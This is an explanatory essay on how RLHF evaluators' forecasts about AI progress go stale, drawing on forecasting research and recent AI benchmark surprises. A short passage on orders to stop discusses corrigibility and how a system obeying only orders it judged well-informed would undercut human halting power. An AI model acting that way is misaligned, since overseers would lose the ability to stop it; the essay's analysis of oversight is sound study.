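# When human evaluators' judgment goes stale during rapid technological change

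## What it means for an evaluator's judgment to go stale

Companies train chatbots and similar AI systems partly by showing people pairs of answers, asking which is better, and adjusting the system to produce more answers of the preferred kind. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on these people, the evaluators, to recognise the better answer. But some answers concern the future, and an evaluator's sense of what is likely is based on what she learned about the world some years earlier. If the world changes quickly, her judgment can still sound sensible after it has stopped being accurate. Whether anyone should then give it less weight depends partly on how forecasts age and partly on who holds authority over the system.

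### From a label to a trained system

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method in three steps. First, developers take a language model that can only continue a text and train it on sample questions and answers until it responds to questions. Next, they collect labels. Each label is one recorded judgment, usually a choice between two answers to the same question. They use a large set of labels to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number as a score. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers.

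The usual reward model rests on a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, the probability that an evaluator prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability (P) of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 88%. Training minimises −log P for the answer the evaluator chose, which widens the gap between its score and the rejected answer's. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, because P depends only on the gap.

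Much of an evaluator's judgment never reaches that formula. The label doesn't record the evaluator's reasons. It usually doesn't record their degree of confidence either, because even where evaluators can mark an answer as "much better" or "slightly better", developers commonly reduce the mark to a plain choice before training, as Lambert notes. A preference for A means only that the evaluator chose it over the alternative on the screen, not that A is correct. The reward model then scores answers that no evaluator has read, so a habitual mistake in the labels can spread well beyond the questions where evaluators made it.

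### A label from early 2025

Suppose that in early 2025 an evaluator compares two answers about whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. The Clay Mathematics Institute posed these seven problems in 2000, with a $1 million prize for each, and mathematicians had since solved one. The first answer says that an AI solution is decades away, while the second calls it a real possibility. She prefers the first, and her choice goes into the training data.

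Her opinion was ordinary at the time. Benjamin Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the median respondent in a December 2024 survey of AI researchers expected no such result until about 2054. Todd, who was more bullish about AI than most, admits to a personal estimate of 7% by December 2027. A stricter question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), required the AI system to work independently and the result to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, with roughly a one in four chance of a result before 2030.

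On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which contains a proof by an internal AI system that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that smooth motion can break down. The system consisted of 10,000 AI agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), and the proof passed a formal check in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. OpenAI had started its model working on all six open Millennium Prize problems a week earlier. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any," according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

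So answer A was wrong. Answer B was safer than it looks, because "a real possibility" would have been consistent with either outcome. This difference affects what we can learn about the evaluator from the event.

### What staleness is, and what resembles it

A judgment is stale when it was once reliable but rests on facts or regularities that no longer hold. For example, an evaluator may have learned that famous open problems stay unsolved through the lifetimes of people who predict their solution, and that computers help with calculation while mathematicians find the proofs. For decades, these patterns would have produced good forecasts. They failed because the process that produces proofs changed, and the evaluator could not have detected that change from the patterns alone.

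An evaluator gives a verdict m on a question whose true answer is y. Her reliability is the probability that m = y, and it can fall because either one changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) studies the case where m changes. The paper's systems decide when to hand a case to a human expert, and they let the expert's accuracy vary over time while assuming that the task stays the same. One study it cites followed 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases that they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The drop came from a change in the readers, not from harder mammograms. Judgment goes stale when y changes and m does not. A break may restore a tired radiologist, but it does nothing for an evaluator whose knowledge is three years out of date. Staleness is hard to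 spot partly because she may still be alert, careful and consistent.

Random error is different from staleness. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated judgments on identical pairs of answers after three days and favoured the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, where choosing at random would give 50%. Much of this inconsistency probably doesn't come from people changing their minds. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in which a person gave different scores to the same exchange with a chatbot, such as 87 and then 54 for one neutral reply, and classifies only one, or 2%, as real instability in a preference. Random errors tend to cancel as labels accumulate, but stale ones don't, because evaluators who learned from the same decade will tend to be wrong in the same direction and will outvote the few who have kept up.

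Not all variation between labels is so harmless. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites research in which the differences between labels have structure and reflect who the annotators are. Some of that structure is lasting bias. For example, an evaluator who favoured long answers in 2020 will still favour them in 2030. More labels will not remove this bias, but a developer who measures it once can correct for it with some confidence that the correction will keep working. A correction for staleness is less reliable because the size of the error depends on how much the world has changed since the last measurement.

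Other tasks were beyond the evaluator from the start. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. They could never have seen the difference from that camera angle, so their judgment had not gone stale. The same is true when a developer asks someone to check a proof she lacks the training to follow. Better tools or a better vantage point might help these evaluators, whereas someone whose judgment has gone stale mostly needs up-to-date information.

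Real labels mix beliefs with preferences. The evaluator in the example may have chosen A because of both an outdated view of AI and a lifelong taste for cautious answers. Only the view of AI goes stale as the technology changes.

Staleness can also set in at two different times. An evaluator's knowledge may already be out of date when she gives a label, or the label may be sound when she gives it and go out of date later, while developers keep training on it. The label from early 2025 is plainly out of date now, but it is much less clear whether the evaluator's judgment was already stale when she gave it. Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend. If the evidence was that balanced, a low probability may have been reasonable, and only the label went stale. The developer needs to retire old data if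 the labels have gone stale, but needs to ask different people or inform the same ones better if the evaluators' knowledge was already out of date.

### Predictions, plans, values and orders to stop

"Judgment" covers several things that an evaluator may express, and they do not age alike.

An evaluator may express a prediction, such as that AI will not solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. She may also give a verdict on a plan that rests on predictions. For example, a foundation might ask a chatbot whether to fund a ten-year programme in which mathematicians work on the Navier-Stokes problem by hand, and she might approve the answer that recommends it, because she expects that no machine will solve the problem first. She may express a value, such as that people's understanding of a proof matters more than how soon it arrives. Or she may give an order, such as to stop a particular run.

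Lang and Forré offer notation that separates belief from value. Describe an AI system's behaviour by a list of features. For each feature ω, let λ(ω) be the extent to which it is really present, ε(ω) the extent to which the evaluator believes it present, and R(ω) how much she likes it. What the behaviour is worth by her own lights is

G = Σ λ(ω) · R(ω),

while her feedback reports

G_O = Σ ε(ω) · R(ω).

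The error in her feedback is the difference, Σ (ε(ω) − λ(ω)) · R(ω). It is zero when her beliefs are right, whatever she values. Lang and Forré discuss false beliefs about what an AI system did, as with the robot hand, but the same algebra applies to forecasts if "gives a well-founded probability" counts as a feature of an answer. The evaluator values well-founded answers, so R is fine, but she wrongly believes that A is well-founded, which makes ε differ from λ for that feature.

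This is why staleness threatens predictions and plans most directly. A prediction is nearly all ε. Events will eventually show whether it was right, and a change in the world can make a good prediction bad even if the evaluator does nothing. A verdict on a plan depends on every prediction behind it, and the evaluator often leaves those predictions unstated. Someone who reads only that she approved the ten-year programme cannot tell whether she did so because she expected machines to be slow or because she loves mathematics.

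A change in values is different from judgment going stale. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons across sessions that spanned up to two weeks. The 404 participants who completed at least three sessions changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison, and more often when it involved more trade-offs. Nothing about kidney transplants had changed in those two weeks, so staleness cannot explain the changed answers; people were either inattentive or reconsidering. For Keswani and colleagues, whether an AI system should follow the earlier or the later preference depends on whether the change was arbitrary or came from adopting new values. No later event refutes the earlier value in the way that a proof refuted answer A. *Controllable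 AI* (2026) warns that a learned reward "can go stale", but it is describing changes in what people want, which call for a different argument from changes in the facts.

Staleness can still affect values indirectly, through the facts they depend on. One of the features in the kidney study was the chance that a patient's immune system would reject the organ. If a new drug made rejection rare and easily treatable, someone who still gave that feature heavy weight would be relying on an outdated fact, though their underlying concern for the patient's life would be as valid as before. Many stated values combine a factual belief with a deeper concern in this way, and it takes some work to find out which part is outdated.

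Orders to stop are different because their authority doesn't depend on the evaluator being right. She might halt a proof search because she wrongly thinks it hopeless. But people want the power to halt a system for occasions when they and the system disagree about the facts, and a system that obeyed only well-informed orders would have to judge which orders those were. Lambert defines corrigibility as a system's capacity to cooperate with what its creators regard as corrective interventions, and notes that utility functions derived from people's preferences may conflict with it. Stale judgment is more likely to do harm here by keeping a supervisor from ordering a stop at all, since someone who is sure that a system can't do some dangerous thing has no reason to watch for it.

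### One surprise or a pattern

The event of September 2026 does not show that the evaluator was incompetent. Events with a probability of 5% happen one time in twenty, and a forecaster who never saw one happen would be stating her probabilities badly. The relevant evidence is her record over many forecasts. She is well calibrated if about 5% of the events to which she gives a 5% chance happen, about 70% of those to which she gives a 70% chance happen, and so on.

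The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, puts a number on accuracy. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result; the score is the average of the squares. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the evaluator had given 5% to the Millennium Prize problem and had made two other forecasts as well:

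| Event | Her probability | Outcome | Squared gap | Outcome minus probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | 0.05 | 1 | 0.9025 | +0.95 |
| An AI system passes a certain exam | 0.70 | 1 | 0.0900 | +0.30 |
| A certain AI product goes on sale | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0400 | −0.20 |
| Average | | | 0.344 | +0.35 |

Her score of 0.344 is worse than she would have got by saying 50% every time. But almost nine tenths of it comes from one event, and on the other two forecasts alone she would have scored 0.065, which is very good. Three forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by. Luck also affects any score. If the true probability of an event is q and she states p, her expected score on it is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and only the first term depends on her forecast.

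The signed average in the table's last column is more relevant to staleness because it can distinguish a forecaster who errs both ways from one who always expects too little. The Brier score alone cannot, since squaring removes the direction of an error. If an evaluator's signed errors hovered around zero for years, then became consistently positive on questions about AI but not on elections or the weather, it would look very much like their knowledge of AI had gone stale.

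Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that an evaluator's judgment is stale, and that if it is, events she rates at 5% really happen 25% of the time. One such surprise is five times as likely if she is stale as if she is not, so it raises the 10% to about 36%, and a second raises it to about 74%. This calculation assumes that the surprises are independent, but forecasts about AI seldom are. If progress in general is faster than she expected, she may miss on ten questions at once for that one reason. Those ten misses would still show that her forecasts need correcting, but they would be weaker evidence about whether she reasoned badly from what she knew.

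The label from early 2025 still has the same weight in the training data as every other label. Should it count for less, and who may decide that: the evaluator, the developer, or the AI system that her label helps train?

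## Why expert forecasts lose accuracy with distance and after a regime change

How much to discount an old judgment depends on how quickly judgments of its kind lose accuracy. Forecasts lose accuracy with distance, because the next decade is harder to predict than the next month even if the world keeps working as it always has. They also lose accuracy after a change in how the world works, when a forecaster who still relies on the old averages will repeatedly err in the same direction. A careful forecaster should be less confident about the distant future, but she may stay just as confident after such a change, because she can't tell from her old experience that it no longer applies.

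### How distance wears a forecast down

Small errors in a yearly probability estimate compound over longer forecasts. Suppose a forecaster puts the yearly chance of an event at 1% when the true figure is 2%. If f is the yearly chance and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. Over five years, she would forecast 4.9% when the correct figure is 9.6%. Over 25 years, she would forecast 22.2% instead of 39.7%, so her error would grow from less than five percentage points to more than seventeen.

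Randomness also makes an expert's forecasts less accurate with distance, even when she has made no mistake. If a quantity moves by an independent random step each year, with a typical size of σ, then the typical error of a forecast h years ahead is σ√h, so a 25-year forecast is five times as uncertain as a one-year forecast. Other quantities keep returning to an average. Her knowledge of their present state eventually stops helping, and her best forecast is then the average. Her errors stop growing, but she no longer has an advantage over anyone who can look up the average.

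Forecasts of US inflation follow much the same pattern. *Predicting Inflation* (Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir, 2018) compares the median forecast from a quarterly survey of academic and private-sector economists with a crude rule that predicts the median of the last 20 inflation figures. From 1995 to early 2010, the economists' forecasts for the current quarter, which was already half over when they answered, missed by 0.89 percentage points on average, while the rule missed by 1.45. For the following four quarters, the economists missed by 1.44 to 1.51 points and the rule by 1.45 to 1.48, so the economists had no advantage beyond the current quarter. Their accuracy held steady over those four quarters only because it had already fallen to the rule's level.

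An error figure means little without a comparison to what a simple rule would have achieved. How fast accuracy decays also depends on the forecaster. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran teams in a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. According to Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, the best participants forecast about as accurately 400 days ahead as ordinary ones did 80 days ahead.

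### What a break does to a forecast

In the late 1990s, the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry worked out that economic forecasts sometimes fail badly for long stretches because of location shifts, which are sudden changes in the average level of the variable being forecast. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) gives a simple version of the argument, in which a variable equals its long-run mean θ, plus the effects of other variables measured from their own averages, plus noise. If θ changes to θ*, the forecaster's average error becomes θ* − θ and stays there until she revises her estimate of θ, even if her model was perfect before the change.

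Other changes do much less harm. If θ stays the same while every other number in the equation changes, including how strongly each of the other variables matters, her errors will be larger but will still average zero. Leaving relevant variables out of the model has the same fairly harmless effect as long as nothing shifts.

Take an economy that has grown by 1% a year for a long time, until growth jumps to 3% and stays there. A forecaster predicts each year's growth by averaging the last ten years. After k years of the new regime, her ten years consist of k threes and 10 − k ones, so her forecast is 1 + 0.2k and her error is

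3 − (1 + 0.2k) = 2(1 − k/10).

| Years of the new regime she has seen (k) | Her forecast | Actual growth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 3% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 3% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.0% | 3% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 2.6% | 3% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 3% | 0 |

Half of the forecaster's error remains after five years, by which time she has made five forecasts in a row that were too low. With a longer memory, the error shrinks more slowly. If she averages over everything she has seen in a 40-year career, her error after k years is 2 × 40/(40 + k) points. It is still 1.8 points after five years and takes 40 years to halve.

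If the forecaster used last year's figure instead, her forecasts would catch up with the jump after one year, but they would also follow every random fluctuation. If growth varies around its mean with a standard deviation of one point, her mean squared error while the mean is stable is 2.0 with last year's figure and 1.1 with the ten-year average. Just after the jump, both methods miss by the full two points. Last year's figure then gives better forecasts for the next five years, and the ten-year average gives better ones after that. Castle and colleagues liken fast-adapting methods to insurance because they are less accurate in ordinary years but more accurate after a break. Whether they are worth using depends on how often breaks come and how large they are.

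Almost none of the detailed structural models that central banks and government agencies relied on predicted the 2008 financial crisis or the recession that followed, according to Hendry and Mizon (2012). Castle and colleagues fitted a standard statistical model of growth, inflation and interest rates to British data up to the end of 2007, then used it to forecast annual growth one quarter ahead until 2011. Its forecasts were too high by 1.2 percentage points on average. When they kept the model's estimated coefficients but started each forecast from the latest figures, so that it was no longer drawn back towards the old average, the average error almost vanished and the typical error (the root mean square) fell from 2.0 points to 1.1. Repairs of this kind can reduce an elaborate model to a naive rule, but such rules are often hard to beat, according to the survey *Forecasting* (2020).

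Yet the same repair made forecasts of British unemployment worse, raising the typical error from 0.9 points to 1.1. Although output had fallen by about 6%, unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%, and its relationship with interest rates and growth, which had held for some 150 years, continued to hold. Because the recession had broken the regularities in one series but not in another, an observer who knew only that Britain was in a historic recession could not have told which forecasts to distrust.

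Corrections to forecasts can also go stale. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports simulations of two corrections that improve forecasts only if the series are persistent, meaning that each value stays fairly close to the one before. When persistence dropped halfway through, both corrections still lowered the mean squared error over the whole period by about a quarter. After the drop, however, they raised the error by 11% and 21%, with the larger increase coming from the correction whose strength was estimated from past data. A developer who adjusts evaluators' forecasts by how far earlier ones fell short runs the same risk.

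A model that explains the last break well can still forecast badly after it. In *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024) used an equation that predicts Britain's monthly output from the previous month's. They fitted it to data from 2019 and 2020, when Covid lockdowns caused the largest fall on record. The equation described those two years very badly but forecast the next 18 months well. Adding terms for the sudden drops and recoveries made it describe the lockdowns closely but forecast badly. The simpler version forecast well because the unexplained jumps had made it rely more on the latest figure and less on the old average.

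### The chimpanzees in Expert Political Judgment

Those results concern statistical models. The best-known evidence about people comes from Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over some 20 years, he collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Journal of Accountancy reported that they had done no better than monkeys throwing darts. Many of the questions offered three possible answers, such as whether a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same, so a dart thrown at random would be right a third of the time.

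Experts in Tetlock's study struggled to beat specialists from other fields who were forecasting outside their own subject. On changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, the experts also had trouble beating a rule that extrapolates from how often such things usually happen. Well-educated outsiders and base rates are both much stronger competition than dart-throwing chimpanzees. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) states that the study did not show experts were no better than the chimpanzees. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock said the major finding was that the experts were seriously overconfident.

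An economist's review at Econlib (2005) points out that Tetlock deliberately left out questions that experts would have found too easy. This makes the experts look worse than they would on the full range of questions people might ask them. The objection is fair, but it helps an evaluator only if she is asked easy questions, and developers have little need of anyone's judgment on those.

Tetlock himself encouraged part of the popular reading when he wrote, in a 2015 book with Dan Gardner, that the accuracy of his experts "declined toward chance five years out". Luke Muehlhauser checked the original figures in a review for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and found a small decline, less than he had assumed. For forecasts one or two years ahead, the experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average. For longer forecasts, mostly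 three to five years ahead, the gap was about 16 points. The share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts captured fell from about 16% to 13%.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

A few of the questions that Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 ran for 25 years, so he and his colleagues could not score the last of them until 2022. They had picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters what they call a sporting chance. One question was whether a given country would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion. Another was whether its borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Forecasters gave probabilities for each country over 5, 10 and 25 years, spending about a minute per country.

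Thirteen people took part in 1988, when the questions covered only nuclear weapons. Four of them counted as experts on nuclear proliferation because they said they had worked or published on it. Of the 34 people who took part in 1997, 11 counted as proliferation experts on the same basis and nine counted as experts on borders. The rest in both years were highly educated generalists.

On proliferation, the experts' mean Brier score was 0.034 and the non-experts' was 0.057. On borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a difference that chance could easily produce. The table compares the scores at each distance with those from always forecasting the true frequency of change. No forecaster could have done that at the time, because it requires knowing how often change would happen.

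| Subject and horizon | How often change happened | Score of the frequency rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

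Tetlock and colleagues estimate that the Brier score rose by about 0.002 for each extra year of distance on proliferation and by 0.005 on borders. Some of this difference has nothing to do with knowledge. More borders changed as time went on, and it is harder to score well on events that happen 23% of the time than on those that happen 10% of the time, which is why the frequency rule also did worse. But the contrast remains when forecasters are compared with the rule. Border forecasters had about a third less error than the rule at five years and only about an eighth less at 25. Proliferation experts had two thirds less error than the rule at ten years and still had half less at 25.

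A likely reason experts forecast nuclear proliferation better than border changes is that a country can't build a bomb without a weapons programme, and the engineering is well understood. Nobody has a comparable theory of when borders will change. In 1997 one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

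The paper acknowledges weaknesses in its data. The samples were small and the forecasters were rushed. The scale went up in steps of 10 percentage points, so someone who thought a change had a 3% chance had to answer either zero or 10%, and 65% of the answers were zero. The forecasts covered subjects that the researchers expected to be predictable, during a period that turned out to be fairly calm. With so few experts, I would not put much weight on the exact size of their advantage.

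The experts' record also depended on that period being calm. In 1997 the proliferation experts gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, and the others gave 13%. No war came, so the experts scored better. If one had come by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 on the question against the others' 0.73. People who expect continuity score well for as long as it lasts, but those scores can't show how they would do after a break.

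### What older forecasts can teach

In a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser looked for collections of decades-old forecasts that predicted at least ten years ahead. His main finding was that they teach us very little. Many are too vague to check. For example, forecasters predicted in 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast is. Others are precise, such as a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. But forecasters seldom said how confident they were or provided a baseline, such as a simple rule's forecast, for comparison. Without this information, we can't tell skilled forecasters from those who chose easy questions. In most cases nobody had planned to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to try hard.

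Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study of more than 400 old forecasts, but it had problems too. It treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that space agencies would have in 1985 for communicating with distant spacecraft. The study counted it as wrong by 13 years because the antennas were already in place in 1972. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

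His review therefore doesn't establish whether people can forecast ten years ahead. The one hint he found comes from the 2011 to 2015 tournament, where the best forecasters were about as accurate 375 days before a question closed as 125 days before. He thinks accuracy could still decline slowly over longer periods, but the tournament had no questions that could test this. In March 2023 he added a reference to the 25-year results, which remain the best direct evidence despite their small samples.

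### When experience deserves trust

*Conditions for intuitive expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) offers a possible explanation for why experts on bombs keep an advantage for decades when experts on borders have none. The two psychologists began with opposite views of expert intuition. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on errors of judgment, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose instincts served them well. They agree that an intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues about what will happen, and the person has had enough opportunity to learn those cues through practice and feedback.

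A nurse who senses that an infant is seriously ill meets both conditions, because illness has early signs and she soon learns whether she was right. Someone who picks stocks by instinct does not meet the first condition, because a publicly known sign that a share will rise would already have raised its price. The signs can be reliable only on average, as in poker, where a skilled player still loses many hands.

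Rapid change undermines the first condition because the cues no longer indicate what they used to. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters fighting a fire in a skyscraper whose heat shielding is unexpectedly damaged. These firefighters may have had years of excellent practice, but on buildings that behave differently. The evaluator who learned that famous mathematical problems stay unsolved was in much the same position.

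Change also makes feedback less useful, especially for long-range forecasts. Suppose someone makes five-year forecasts throughout a 20-year career. In a stable field, she will see how 15 years' worth of them turned out and can use what she learns to improve later ones. If the field changes fundamentally every four years, she learns each result only after the regime in which she made the forecast has ended. She still gets the same amount of feedback, but all of it is about conditions that no longer exist.

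An evaluator is unlikely to notice that her judgment has become less accurate. People can't tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill or from a rough shortcut, so confidence is poor evidence that a judgment is sound. A developer can't learn by asking evaluators how sure they are whether their experience still applies.

Kahneman and Klein were more pessimistic about politics. They inferred from Tetlock's early results that long-term forecasting of large historical events must fail because history is too complex. The proliferation results are evidence against so broad a claim, but they fit the two conditions fairly well, since weapons programmes leave valid cues and specialists spend their careers learning them.

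### Do newcomers adapt faster?

If old experience misleads after a break, people with less of it might do better. Tetlock repeats an example from John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, who said the analysts quickest to see that East Germany was falling apart were new to the subject, while the veterans were the slowest. McLaughlin said he could think of many other examples from inside the agency.

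A psychology experiment by Bruner and Potter suggests how this could happen. People looked at a blurry picture that slowly became clearer. Those who watched from the beginning took longer to recognise the object than those who joined halfway. Tetlock thinks the early viewers made up stories about the first blobs and then found it hard to drop them. Kahneman, who was in the audience, called this "familiarity with inferior information". The forecaster who averages over 40 years has a similar problem, although her old information was good when she acquired it.

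But the story about East Germany starts from a collapse that did happen, so it leaves out any newcomers who predicted collapses that never came. People who are quick to notice real change may also be quick to see change that isn't there. In the 25-year study, when generalists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 45% of the time, compared with 23% for experts. On borders, the two groups were wrong about equally often. The nuclear result suggests that people without deep knowledge raise more false alarms, but the evidence is indirect because being an outsider to a subject is not the same as being new to it.

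The British recession forecasts suggest that combining old knowledge with recent evidence may work better than relying on either alone. An equation fitted to 50 years of growth figures had a typical error of 1.65 percentage points during the recession. A rule that repeated the last growth figure did about equally badly, at 1.61. When Castle and colleagues kept the old equation and added its most recent error to each new forecast, the typical error fell to 0.98. If human judgment works at all like this, the best judge after a regime change would be a veteran who has accepted that the level has changed but still knows how the parts fit together.

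This evidence doesn't show whether many veterans manage that, because none of it follows people with different amounts of experience through the same regime change and scores all their forecasts. Until someone does this, seniority is a weak reason to trust an evaluator's judgment less than a newcomer's.

### Why there is no single discount rate

The evidence doesn't supply a fixed percentage by which developers could reduce a label's weight for each year between the forecast and the event. A rate that suited the inflation forecasts would give no weight to expert forecasts beyond the current quarter. Applied to nuclear proliferation, it would discard judgments that still had half the error of the frequency rule after 25 years. A rate that suited the proliferation forecasts would give far too much weight to inflation forecasts and somewhat too much to forecasts about borders.

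The error a break causes doesn't depend mainly on how far ahead someone is forecasting. The forecaster with the ten-year average is wrong by two points about the very next year, and her forecasts then improve as she takes in new data. It would make sense to discount her forecasts most heavily just after the break, then less as she updates. A developer who knows that she is guessing too low can also raise her forecasts instead of ignoring them. The discount would apply only to the subjects that the break has reached, which in Britain after 2008 included growth but not unemployment. The most relevant evidence for judging an evaluator's expectations about AI is the record of forecasts about AI.

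## How forecasts of AI progress have fared since 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests, and the rest were experts. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later.

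By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve in four tests:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
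| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because a model that reasons better will tend to do better on all of these tests. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

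An analysis on Open Philanthropy's website found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence.

### What a standing panel expected

Since the summer of 2025, the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that asking the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

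Late in 2025, panelists forecast the best score any AI model would achieve on the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published these forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

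A reader pointed out in a comment under the article that the score came from only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, so it added only two to that total. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so it is fair to caution against reading much into one score. But the experts' forecast for 2026 was equivalent to solving about two of the 15 problems, and Todd gives an even higher score of 53% by the end of 2025.

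Forecasts for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, fell further behind. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, was more bullish than most and predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The panel also forecast the longest 80% time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a human expert would need for software tasks that the model completes four times out of five. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model,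 according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Most of the growth that the experts expected over eight months had appeared in less than three weeks.

The same survey repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists used a ten-level scale that ranks credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of them stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than a level and 11% moved down by more than that.

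These revisions are small for nine months of surprises, but they don't prove that the panelists failed to learn. Someone can accept that AI writes better programs than she expected and still doubt that it will matter as much as agriculture did. The superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did, which brought the two groups' forecasts close together.

### The median date of 2054

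In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving a problem like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. AI Impacts had run earlier surveys in the series in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to its *FAQ*. Respondents in 2023 expected such a result in 27 years, or around 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The median date had therefore moved about four years later by the December 2024 survey, but AI solved such a problem less than two years after that survey.

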